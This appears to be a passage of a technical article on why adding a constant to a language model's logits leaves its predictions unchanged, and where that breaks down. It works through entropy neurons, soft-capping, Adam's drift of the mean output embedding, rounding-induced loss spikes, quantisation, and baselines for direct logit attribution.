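However, making the residual stream x larger does not by itself flatten the prediction. As *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out, RMSNorm(αx) = RMSNorm(x) for any positive α, because the numerator and denominator both scale by α. The logit differences shrink only if x grows mainly in directions that contribute little to them.

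We can see this by adding a third coordinate to the toy model. Let every output embedding have a 0 there; any other common value would only shift all the logits equally. Let every learned weight in RMSNorm be √3, so that h equals 3x divided by the length of x. If x = (1, 2, 2), its length is 3, so h = x and the logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. If some component then raises the third coordinate from 2 to 5.57, the length of x doubles to 6 and the logits fall to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are the same as at T = 2, although the component contributed nothing directly to any logit. If it had doubled all three coordinates, the prediction would have stayed the same.

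The comparison with temperature is exact only without bias terms. LayerNorm's offset β and any output bias b_i are added after the division, so w_i · β and b_i do not shrink as the denominator grows. Suppose "the" has an output bias of 2 in the example, so the logits start at (3, 2, 1, 2). Doubling the denominator changes them to (1.5, 1, 0.5, 2), and "the" now has a higher logit than Paris. Changing the temperature could not do this, because it would divide the bias as well. As the denominator grows, the prediction approaches the softmax of the bias terms alone, which need not be uniform.

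### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some models appear to use the normalisation to adjust how confident their predictions are. An MLP layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's vector of output weights and adds the results to the residual stream. In 2023 Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov described neurons in GPT-2 models that had unusually large output weights but little interaction with the unembedding matrix. Wes Gurnee and colleagues independently rediscovered them and named them entropy neurons, because changing their activations affected the entropy of the prediction more than changing those of other neurons. Their large output weights were puzzling because training usually penalises large weights, so they are unlikely to survive unless they help the model.

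Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced the effect to the final normalisation. They centred the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small. For each neuron in the last layer, they then measured how much the cosine similarity between its output weights and the tokens' output embeddings varied over the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron raises or lowers all the logits by nearly the same amount, which the softmax ignores. They compared six neurons that had low variance and large weights with 100 random neurons from the same layer.

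They measured each neuron's effect by replacing its activation with its average value and recording the absolute change in the loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this twice, once letting the LayerNorm denominator respond to the change and once holding it fixed. The two results were about the same for the random neurons, but holding the denominator fixed removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

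The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps a 768-dimensional hidden state to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on any centred logit. The entropy neurons add almost exclusively to these directions, like the component that raised the third coordinate in the toy model.

Xu's experiment in the first section changed the hidden state along similar directions, but after the normalisation, so its effects came through the logits themselves. The entropy neurons act before the normalisation, so changes along these directions can also affect the output through the normalisation.

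Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing the mechanism. They replaced the varying denominator in each LayerNorm of the GPT-2 models with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and trained the models briefly after each step so they could adapt. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

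The altered model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. The loss of the entropy neurons probably does not explain all of this difference. Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes, such as the more variable inputs that layers now receive. Extra training alone, with LayerNorm left in place, also weakened the neurons' effect.

Stolfo and colleagues estimated that the denominator accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models. One possible cause of the difference is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. In the version trained with dropout, the unembedding matrix amplified the weakest ten or so directions much less, which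 gives entropy neurons more scope to write to the residual stream with little direct effect on the logits.

In GPT-2 Small, the strongest of these neurons seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. In one web text, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a probability close to 1 as the continuation of "Mes", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss. The same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct.

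The neuron's effect is largest when the model can predict the next token by copying repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens. During the repetition, they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. For short repeated phrases in ordinary web text, the largest fall was 20%. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which compares the neurons' effect to a higher softmax temperature, notes that these tests covered only exact repetition. They don't show what happens when a model has to weigh a retrieved document against what it learned in training.

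A related experiment suggests that some neurons with this profile do more than act as a temperature. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by its own opening, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then replaced the activations of the last layer's entropy neurons with their averages. On prompts where Phi-1.5 had originally given neither the false answer nor the one it had learned, it now copied the false answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% when random sets of neurons were replaced. Llama-3-8B did so 6.2% of the time when its entropy neurons were replaced.

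These effects are small, but a pure temperature could not have produced any of them, because the models always chose the most probable token and a temperature never changes which token that is. Llama-3-8B also has no bias terms that could change the order, so its neurons must have affected the logit differences directly. This fits another finding, that the neurons selected in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than other neurons, whereas those selected in GPT-2 had larger ones.

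Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chatbots differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. This comparison is of weights, so the neurons could still be more active in one model than in the other.

Models can become less confident without using the denominator. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. In Pythia models, less confident predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies in the training text. A high temperature would instead push predictions towards giving every token the same probability.

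One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens. The model otherwise predicts these tokens more often than they occur, so the neuron brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies. Unlike a temperature, this neuron changes some logit differences more than others and can change the tokens' ranking.

### Biases and penalties

Adding a bias b to one token's logit changes its difference from every other logit by b. A model's learned biases are determined only up to a constant, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If g adds fixed biases to the logits z, then g(z + c1) = g(z) + c1, so shifting the logits before or after adding the biases gives the same result. If the software adds the bias before it applies the temperature T, the bias is also divided by T.

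Some repetition penalties subtract a fixed amount from the logit of each token that has already occurred in the text. Like a bias, this kind of penalty has the same effect on the probabilities whatever constant is added to all the logits. Another common penalty divides the logit of a repeated token by a number such as 1.2 if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by that number if the logit is negative. Its effect depends on the constant, because adding a constant can change a logit's sign.

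Suppose "Paris" has already occurred in the text of the running example. The penalty lowers its logit from 3 to 2.5, and its probability falls from 0.644 to 0.523. The twin, whose logits are all 100 lower, makes the same predictions without the penalty. With the penalty, its logit for "Paris" falls from −97 to −116.4, and the probability falls from 0.644 to about seven in a billion.

### Removing tokens and renormalising

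Samplers often exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both methods set the other logits to minus infinity, so the remaining tokens share all the probability. Neither method depends on the free constant, because both choose tokens using only the probabilities.

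Temperature can change which tokens top-p sampling keeps, but not which tokens top-k keeps. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, Paris and London have a combined probability of 0.881, so top-p also keeps Rome and drops "the". If the software applies T = 2 before top-p, the three cities have a combined probability of only 0.898, so top-p keeps all four tokens.

Suppose top-k keeps only Paris and London. Their probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Both log-probabilities increase by 0.127, so the log-odds between them remain 1. But we can no longer tell from the output that the pair originally had 88.1% of the probability.

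The lost total matters more when a researcher chooses the set. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose a model gives them 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 on one question, and a hundredth of those values on another. After renormalising, option A scores 0.632 on both questions. But on the second question, the model gave more than 99% of the probability to other tokens, perhaps because it was about to begin a sentence instead of naming a letter.

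Reporting the total alongside the scores avoids the problem. For a set of tokens S, its logarithm is

log Σ_{i∈S} p_i = log Σ_{i∈S} exp(z_i) − LSE(z)

This is −0.05 for the first question and −4.66 for the second.

### Soft-capping

Soft-capping replaces each logit z by s·tanh(z/s) before the softmax. Since tanh is nearly linear close to zero and levels off at −1 and 1, the capped logits lie between −s and s. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 2 uses soft-capping to keep training stable and that the default value of s is 30. Gemma 4 also has a soft-cap.

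The graph of tanh is not a straight line, so soft-capping breaks the invariance for the logits before the cap. Here is the running example with s = 30, first as it stands and then with 30 added to every logit:

| Token | Logit | Capped | Probability | Logit + 30 | Capped | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2.990 | 0.642 | 33 | 24.015 | 0.405 |
| London | 2 | 1.997 | 0.238 | 32 | 23.646 | 0.280 |
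| Rome | 1 | 1.000 | 0.088 | 31 | 23.257 | 0.190 |
| the | 0 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 30 | 22.848 | 0.126 |

After capping, the difference between Paris and London is 0.993 before the shift and 0.369 after it. Around a logit z, the cap multiplies small differences by 1 − tanh²(z/s). This factor is almost 1 near zero and 0.369 halfway between 32 and 33, where the cap has about the same effect as a temperature of 2.7. Unlike a temperature, however, soft-capping does not preserve the ratios between differences, because the factor varies from token to token. After the shift, the three gaps in the table are 0.369, 0.389 and 0.409.

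The effect of a tanh on shift invariance depends on where it is applied. Dynamic Tanh, which Baroni and colleagues mention, is a proposed replacement for normalisation layers that applies a tanh to each coordinate of the residual stream. It acts before the unembedding matrix, so it leaves the shift invariance of the logits intact.

In a soft-capped model, the level of the logits before the cap does affect the predictions. We still can't recover that level from the predictions, because the softmax receives the capped logits, and adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if we add 20 to each capped logit in the third column of the table and then invert the cap, we get uncapped logits of 30.34, 28.07, 26.02 and 24.14, which give the same probabilities as 3, 2, 1 and 0.

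Before the cap, the gap between the Paris and London logits is 2.27 in one set and 1 in the other, so with a soft-cap the predictions do not determine even the differences between the uncapped logits. They determine only the differences between the capped logits, which equal the log-odds. The cap does limit the constant we can add to the capped logits, because they must stay between −30 and 30. In this example, the constant must be strictly between −30 and 27.01.

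Soft-capping also affects the twin models of the previous section, because subtracting a vector a from every row of W changes a soft-capped model's predictions. Kadav and colleagues subtract such a vector before they compress the unembedding matrix. For Gemma 4, they keep a and add a · h back to every logit just before the cap. This takes one extra dot product per prediction, compared with one per vocabulary token to compute the logits. Before compression, the edited model's predictions differed from the original's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where zero means identical predictions.

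## What training does to the free constant

Because of shift invariance, the training loss doesn't determine the overall level of a model's raw logits. That level comes from the random initial weights and side effects of the optimizer. It wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a large constant offset in the logits can ruin a training run.

### The gradient sums to zero

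At each training step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then moves the weights in a direction that should reduce the loss. At a single position, the loss is the log-normaliser minus the correct token's logit. The derivative of LSE(z) with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i. If y now stands for the vector with a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other token, the derivative of the loss is

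∂loss/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

If Paris is the correct token in the running example, the gradient is (−0.356, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032). Its entries sum to zero because the entries of p and of y each sum to one. Shift invariance requires this, since the sum is the rate at which the loss changes when all the logits increase by the same amount. The sum is also zero when the target is a whole distribution over tokens (*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, 2026).

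Since z_i = w_i · h, the gradient for row i of the unembedding matrix is (p_i − y_i)h. Plain gradient descent multiplies this by a learning rate η and subtracts it:

w_i ← w_i − η(p_i − y_i)h

The correct token's row moves towards h and all the others move away from it. These movements sum to zero, so the mean output embedding μ doesn't change. A training step averages the gradients of many positions, but each position's gradients sum to zero across the rows, so the average does too. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients, preserves the zero sum. So does gradient clipping, which shrinks all the gradients by the same factor when they are too large. If the model has output biases, their mean stays fixed for the same reason.

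This is an example of a general law. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) proves that symmetries of a network lead to quantities that training conserves, much as Noether's theorem links symmetries to conservation laws in physics. If adding the same number to a group of weights leaves the loss unchanged, training conserves their sum. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, but for this symmetry the argument above works for steps of any size.

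Under plain gradient descent, then, μ keeps its initial value, which is usually tiny. Stollenwerk and colleagues start each output embedding as a random vector with a length of about 1. The average of 50,304 such vectors has a length of about 1/√50,304 ≈ 0.0045. The mean logit, μ · h, can still change as the network learns to produce different hidden states h, but not by much. If h has 1,024 coordinates with a root mean square of 1, its length is 32, so the mean logit must lie between about −0.14 and 0.14.

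The constant doesn't affect the gradients in the rest of the network either. The gradient that passes back into h is the sum of the rows of W, weighted by p − y. Subtracting a vector a from every row doesn't change this sum, because the weights add up to zero. Suppose we train two models on the same data, and they start out identical except that every row of W differs by a. In exact arithmetic, any method whose updates depend only on the gradients will update both models in the same way, so their rows will still differ by a at the end of training.

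All this assumes that the unembedding matrix is separate from the input embeddings. If a model uses one matrix for both, the matrix also receives gradients from the input side, which need not sum to zero.

### How Adam moves the mean

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction that matters mainly in the early steps, the update is

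weight ← weight − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division gives weights with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. This suits language, because the rows of rare tokens usually have small gradients.

Adam also breaks the zero sum, as *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed. The averages m still add up to zero over the vocabulary, but Adam divides each one by a different number before applying it, so the results generally don't add up to zero.

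At the very first step, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value, so every weight moves by η whatever the size of its gradient. In the toy model, with h = (1, 2), η = 0.1 and Paris as the correct token, Adam adds 0.1 to both coordinates of the Paris row and subtracts 0.1 from both coordinates of the other three. The table shows the logits for the same h after one step of each method:

| | Before | After gradient descent | After Adam |
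|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 3.178 | 3.3 |
| London | 2 | 1.882 | 1.7 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.956 | 0.7 |
| the | 0 | −0.016 | −0.3 |
| Mean logit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |

With four tokens, one row moves up and three move down. With 50,000, one row would move up and 49,999 would move down, so μ would move by almost the full step.

In later steps, v depends on how often a token occurs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v during training and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Since Adam divides by the square root of v, a token a hundred times rarer gets an effective learning rate about ten times as high.

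Earlier researchers noticed that output embeddings shift together during training and attributed this to the "common enemy effect", in which every row except the correct token's moves away from h. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this explanation is incomplete, because the many small movements away from h exactly cancel the one large movement towards it until Adam rescales them.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which Adam has no memory and every weight moves by η at every step. The rows of all tokens absent from a batch then move by the same vector, however improbable the tokens are. Under plain gradient descent, these rows move in proportion to the tokens' probabilities, and the rare steps in which a token does occur cancel the drift on average. In the extreme case, the drift remains because the frequent small pushes outweigh the rare large ones. The paper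 is about reinforcement learning, where the logits of rare tokens fall when the sampled answers score better than expected overall and rise when they score worse. Training after the initial stage can therefore move the level of the logits in either direction.

To test their explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk designed Coupled Adam, which replaces v for each token's row with its average over the vocabulary. All the rows then share the same divisor, and the zero sum returns. They compared it with standard Adam and with gradient descent with momentum, changing only the method for the embeddings. In models with 125 million parameters, the length of μ at the end of training was:

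| Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 billion | 1.58 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 billion | 2.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

After training on 20 billion tokens with standard Adam, μ was 82% as long as the average embedding. The drift was smaller in bigger models, and Coupled Adam was less effective in them. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the length of μ was 0.96 under Adam and 0.49 under Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that the remaining drift comes from the input side, because their models used one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding.

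Coupled Adam also reduced the loss in most of the long training runs, for example from 3.03 to 2.97 in the smallest model when trained on 20 billion tokens. But it changes the relative sizes of the rows' updates, and therefore the logit differences as well as the mean, so the lower loss doesn't show that the drift of μ had increased the loss.

### Methods that limit the constant

Developers use several methods to keep logits from growing, and these favour different constants.

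Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. It therefore favours small weights, and subtracting μ from every row of W gives a smaller matrix with the same predictions. Kadav and colleagues express this exactly. If W has V rows and W_c is its centred version, the sums of their squared entries satisfy

‖W‖² = ‖W_c‖² + V‖μ‖²

Weight decay thus moves μ towards zero, while Adam moves it away. If Adam added the same small vector δ to μ at every step and weight decay removed a fraction λ of μ, μ would settle at δ/λ. With λ = 10⁻⁴, a common value in experiments, this is 10,000 times δ, so the constant can remain large despite weight decay.

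Google researchers introduced z-loss in 2022, when they trained the language model PaLM. It adds a penalty to the loss, usually with λ = 10⁻⁴:

z-loss = λ (log Σ_j exp(z_j))² = λ LSE(z)²

The penalty is zero when the log-normaliser is zero, and the raw logits are then the log-probabilities. The penalty's derivative with respect to z_i is 2λ LSE(z) p_i. In the running example, these derivatives add up to 0.0007, while the cross-entropy gradient for Paris alone is −0.356. But the cross-entropy gradient doesn't move the logits up or down together, so even this weak penalty can affect their overall level.

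A model can satisfy z-loss only approximately, because shifting the rows of W changes the constant by a linear function of h, and the log-normaliser is not linear in h. A model that satisfied z-loss perfectly would have a mean logit of −log V or lower, rather than zero, because the mean log-probability is never above −log V. For 50,304 tokens, that limit is −10.83. Stollenwerk and colleagues found negative mean logits in the models they trained with z-loss.

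An alternative, μ-centring, subtracts μ, the mean of the rows of W, from each row after every training step. If the model has no output bias, this makes the mean logit exactly zero in every context. μ-loss instead adds the penalty λ‖μ‖² to the loss to keep μ close to zero.

Here is what each method favours, with the logit that Paris would have if the model kept its current prediction and satisfied the method perfectly:

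| Method | What it favours | Logit of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Small weights, and therefore a small μ | 1.5 |
| μ-loss | A small μ | 1.5 |
| μ-centring | A mean logit of exactly zero | 1.5 |
| z-loss | A log-normaliser of zero | −0.440 |
| Max-z loss | A largest logit of zero | 0 |

Max-z loss, a variant of z-loss used to train the Chinese model Baichuan 2, penalises the square of the largest logit, so it makes the most probable token the reference token. Soft-capping bounds the logits but doesn't favour a particular constant within those bounds.

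### When a harmless constant ruins a run

The methods above exist because large logits can make the loss rise suddenly or never recover. Shift invariance makes this puzzling, because if the predictions and gradients don't depend on μ, its drift shouldn't harm training.

The explanation is rounding, which can erase small differences between large logits, as it did earlier with 3.1 and 3.2. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example in which one of eleven tokens has a logit of 128.5 and the other ten have 128. The first token's probability should be 1 / (1 + 10 exp(−0.5)) = 0.142. In bfloat16, however, 128.5 rounds to 128, so all eleven tokens have the same logit and the first token's probability falls to 1/11 = 0.091. Subtracting the largest logit before exponentiating doesn't help, because the difference is already lost. If the logits had been 0.5 and 0, bfloat16 would have stored them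 exactly.

To compare the remedies, Stollenwerk and colleagues tested six methods on models of five sizes, from 16 million to 221 million parameters, training each model on 13.1 billion tokens. They used seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, because small models trained at high learning rates can reproduce instabilities that otherwise appear in large ones. They ran every combination of method, size and learning rate twice, once with a separate unembedding matrix and once with a matrix shared with the input embeddings, for 420 runs in total.

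Their measure, learning-rate sensitivity, is the average amount by which a model's final loss exceeds the best loss that any of the seven rates achieved. A run that ends with a higher loss than it started with counts as if it had ended at its starting loss. A sensitivity of zero would mean that every learning rate worked equally well. At 221 million parameters, the results were:

| Method | Separate matrices | Shared matrix |
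|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| μ-centring | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| μ-loss | 0.056 | 0.058 |

Whether a run diverges depends partly on chance, so Stollenwerk and colleagues treat the last three methods as equally good. They rank z-loss below these three and weight decay below z-loss. In the runs that used no remedy and diverged, μ had become large and partly aligned with the hidden states, which gives the logits a large shared component.

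z-loss was also harder to tune. Raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 100 increased its sensitivity at 221 million parameters from 0.109 to 2.166, while for μ-loss the same change made almost no difference. This is probably because a model can reduce μ to zero without changing any prediction. z-loss pushes hardest on the most probable tokens, so a strong penalty interferes with what the model is learning.

The μ-centring result is the most informative for the puzzle. With separate matrices, μ-centring does not change training in exact arithmetic, yet it reduced the sensitivity from 0.412 to 0.061, so the benefit must come from rounding.

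Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* by varying the precision of the output layer. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount, using AdamW without weight decay. One version of the output layer used the 32-bit format FP32 throughout. The "mixed" version, standard in large training runs, stored the weights in FP32 but converted them to bfloat16 (BF16) for the multiplication. The "true" version also stored the weights and Adam's running averages in BF16. All other layers used mixed precision in every run.

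In some runs, the loss looked healthy for most of training, then began to rise and didn't recover. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike, and count one when the loss is at least 0.01 above its best so far for three evaluations in a row during the second half of training. The table shows how many of the five runs failed at each peak learning rate. A dash marks a combination without reported results.

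| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 true | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but without doing harm. To measure the rounding error, Chen and colleagues regularly recomputed the logits in FP32 from the same hidden states and took the root mean square of the differences from the BF16 logits. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The ratio of the error to the spread of the logits increased with the ratio of the mean logit to that spread, as the rounding explanation predicts.

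μ-centring and z-loss each kept the error small and prevented the failures in all five mixed-precision runs at the highest learning rate. So did training the output layer by gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't move μ in the first place. In BF16 true, however, this third method reached a noticeably higher loss than the other two.

Rounding of the logits may not be the only cause. When a model is very confident, the computer can round the correct token's probability to 1 and its gradient to 0, while other tokens keep small positive gradients. The gradients then no longer sum to zero, and even plain gradient descent would move μ. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), which adopts the training set-up of Stollenwerk and colleagues, measures how often this "softmax collapse" occurs in a language model. Chen and colleagues tried a version of the cross-entropy loss that avoids the problem, and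 it prevented every failure in the mixed-precision runs, although the logits and their rounding errors kept growing. In BF16 true, it only delayed the failures. The mixed-precision failures therefore seem to require errors in both the gradient and the logits.

Chen and colleagues caution that they used unusually high learning rates to provoke the spikes, so their findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise in larger models under normal conditions. They also trained their smallest models for far longer than is typical for their size.

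### Rounding the weights of a finished model

The constant can also matter after training, when developers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Kadav and colleagues compared twins of each model by subtracting a vector tμ, where t is a number, from every row of W before compressing it. Setting t = 0 leaves the matrix unchanged, and t = 1 gives ordinary centring. Before compression, the twins of models without a soft-cap reproduced the original predictions to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 10⁻⁹.

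Kadav and colleagues then rounded W to 4 bits per weight. The simplest method gives each group of 128 weights a shared scale and rounds each weight to the nearest of 15 evenly spaced values. Subtracting tμ changes the range of each group and the position of every weight relative to those values, so twins round differently. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the divergence between the rounded model's predictions and the original ones was 1.23 at t = 0, 0.81 at t = 1 and 0.35 at t = 4. They chose t = 4 from 14 candidates using one set of Wikipedia articles and measured the divergence on others. On 26 further articles, not used in either step, the divergence fell from 1.20 to 0.35.

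At t = 4, the twin's mean output embedding is −3μ, three times as long as the original and in the opposite direction. Its logits are therefore further from centred than the original's. The total squared error in the logits was about three times as large at t = 4 as at t = 0, but nearly all of the increase came from tokens with a probability below one in a million. For tokens with a probability of at least 1%, which hold about 85% of the probability, the squared error fell from 36.9 to 10.4.

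The best constant for compression varies between models. Centring helped Phi-4-mini, but in a similar test it increased the divergence for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.029. Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3 already lost little accuracy at 4 bits, and the best t improved them only slightly. With GPTQ, a more sophisticated rounding method, Phi-4-mini also had less divergence to remove, but t = 4 still reduced it from 0.158 to 0.059.

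### What the level of a raw logit reflects

The value of a raw logit depends partly on how the model was trained, including the optimiser, the length of training and any penalty on the logits. Adam moves μ, for example, while plain gradient descent does not. Developers make different choices, and OLMo 2 used z-loss while Gemma 2 used soft-capping. If z-loss had worked perfectly, OLMo 2's logits would equal log-probabilities, so none could be above zero. In Gemma 2, a logit of 12 is well within the cap of 30.

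The architecture also affects the level. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models with 162 million parameters at a high learning rate, varying only whether RMSNorm had learned weights within each pair. In every run without these weights, the mean logit swung sharply and the loss spiked, while all five runs with them trained smoothly and the mean logit drifted much less. The random seed can matter too, since one model without spikes differed from a spiking one only in its seed.

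In open models, μ appears to be far from negligible after normal training. Kadav and colleagues found that V‖μ‖² was 3.4% of ‖W‖², the sum of the squared weights, for Gemma 3, 14.2% for Qwen3.5 and 16.4% for Phi-4-mini. This makes μ about 18%, 38% and 40% as long as a typical output embedding. If the rows of Gemma 3's matrix were independent random vectors centred on zero, the expected share would be one divided by the vocabulary size, or 1/262,208. The actual share is about 9,000 times as large.

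These shares mean that the mean logit can vary considerably between contexts, though its value also depends on the angle between μ and each hidden state. If a researcher tracks the raw logit of "Paris" across prompts or training checkpoints, some of the movement may come from μ · h and have no effect on any prediction. We can't attribute all of μ to Adam's effect on the output side, at least in Phi-4-mini, which uses one matrix for both input and output.

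## Direct logit attribution

Researchers use direct logit attribution to find which parts of a model are responsible for a prediction such as "Paris". The logit of Paris is a sum with one term per component, so they can calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer adds to it. This requires only one run of the model and some multiplication. But the model's predictions determine neither the logit nor the terms of the sum. If a head adds 4 to the logit of every token, it has no effect on the probability of Paris. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting a baseline from each term. Several baselines are in use, and the choice can change whether a component appears to help or hurt a token.

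### The attribution formula

The method starts from the residual-stream sum in the first section, written here with one term for each of n components:

x = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n

Here u_k is the output of component k, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also counts single neurons as components. In a model with Attention Residuals, u_k has to include the weight the model assigned to that component in the given context.

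The next step is to freeze the final normalisation. The researcher runs the model, records the divisor RMS(x), and from then on treats it as a fixed number r. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do this because it makes each layer's effect on the logits linear and matches the calculation that the model actually carried out. The researcher then multiplies each output by the learned weights γ and by the unembedding matrix W. The contribution of component k to the logit of token i is

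z_i^(k) = w_i · (γ ⊙ u_k) / r

and the contributions of all n components add up to z_i.

LayerNorm needs only small changes. Subtracting the mean coordinate is linear, so it can be done to each u_k separately, and r becomes the standard deviation. LayerNorm's offset and any output bias also add to each logit. They belong to no component, so they get a separate entry.

Now average a component's contributions over the whole vocabulary. Since the average of the rows of W is the mean output embedding μ, the result is μ · (γ ⊙ u_k) / r, and each contribution splits in two:

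z_i^(k) = μ · (γ ⊙ u_k) / r + (w_i − μ) · (γ ⊙ u_k) / r

The first term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The component's direct effect on the prediction therefore comes entirely from the second term, which differs between tokens.

The first term also differs between twin models. Subtracting a vector a from every row of W changes it by −a · (γ ⊙ u_k) / r and leaves the second term the same. By choosing a, we can give any component with a non-zero output whatever raw contribution to Paris we like, without changing any predictions. The first term need not be small in practice, because training can leave μ far from zero.

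### A worked example

Take the running example and raise every logit by 4, which leaves the probabilities at 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Suppose that three components, A, B and C, produce these logits:

| Token | A | B | C | Total logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| London | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Rome | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| the | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Here is what each component contributes to Paris, first as a raw number and then after subtracting each of three baselines:

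| Contribution to Paris | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Minus the mean over all tokens | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Minus the contribution to London | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Minus the probability-weighted mean | 0 | 0.625 | −0.118 | 0.507 |

Component A ranks first in the raw numbers, but removing it while keeping the divisor fixed would lower every logit by 4 and leave the prediction unchanged. With all three baselines, A scores zero and B has a positive score for Paris. C scores 0.25 with the first baseline and below zero with the other two. It raises the Paris logit by 1 and the London logit by 2, so its score depends on how much weight the baseline gives to London.

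All three baselines are special cases of one formula. Choose weights q_j that add up to one, and subtract the weighted average of the component's contributions:

z_i^(k) − Σ_j q_j z_j^(k)

Adding the same constant to all of a component's logit contributions raises both a token's contribution and the weighted average subtracted from it by that constant, so their difference doesn't change. Centring gives every token the same weight in that average, comparing two tokens gives all the weight to the foil token, and the last row of the table uses the model's own probabilities as weights.

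Because the weights add up to one, the score is also a weighted average of the differences between Paris and each token. For C, these differences are 0 for Paris, −1 for London, 1 for Rome and 1 for "the". Their plain average is 0.25, and their probability-weighted average is −0.237 + 0.087 + 0.032 = −0.118.

The total in the second row is the centred logit of Paris, and the total in the third row is the log-odds of Paris against London. The total in the last row, 0.507, is the log-probability of Paris (−0.440) plus the entropy of the prediction.

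### From contributions to log-probabilities

The probability-weighted baseline comes from asking how the log-probability would respond to a small change in a component. Suppose we multiply component k's output by 1 + ε, where ε is tiny, and keep the divisor fixed. The logit of each token j changes by ε z_j^(k). The derivative of the log-normaliser with respect to z_j is p_j, as we saw when calculating the training gradient, so the log-normaliser changes by about ε Σ_j p_j z_j^(k). Subtracting this from the change in the logit gives

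Δlog p_i ≈ ε (z_i^(k) − Σ_j p_j z_j^(k))

The bracket is the entry in the last row of the table. Making B 1% stronger raises the log-probability of Paris by about 0.006, and making C 1% stronger lowers it by about 0.001.

For larger changes, the approximation can fail badly. If we remove C, the logits become 6, 4, 5 and 4, and the log-probability of Paris falls from −0.440 to −0.494, even though a small increase in C also lowers it. As we scale C up from zero, Paris first gains on Rome and "the", and its log-probability rises to about −0.420 when C is at two-thirds of its strength. Beyond that point, London's gain on Paris outweighs this effect, and the log-probability falls back to −0.440 at full strength.

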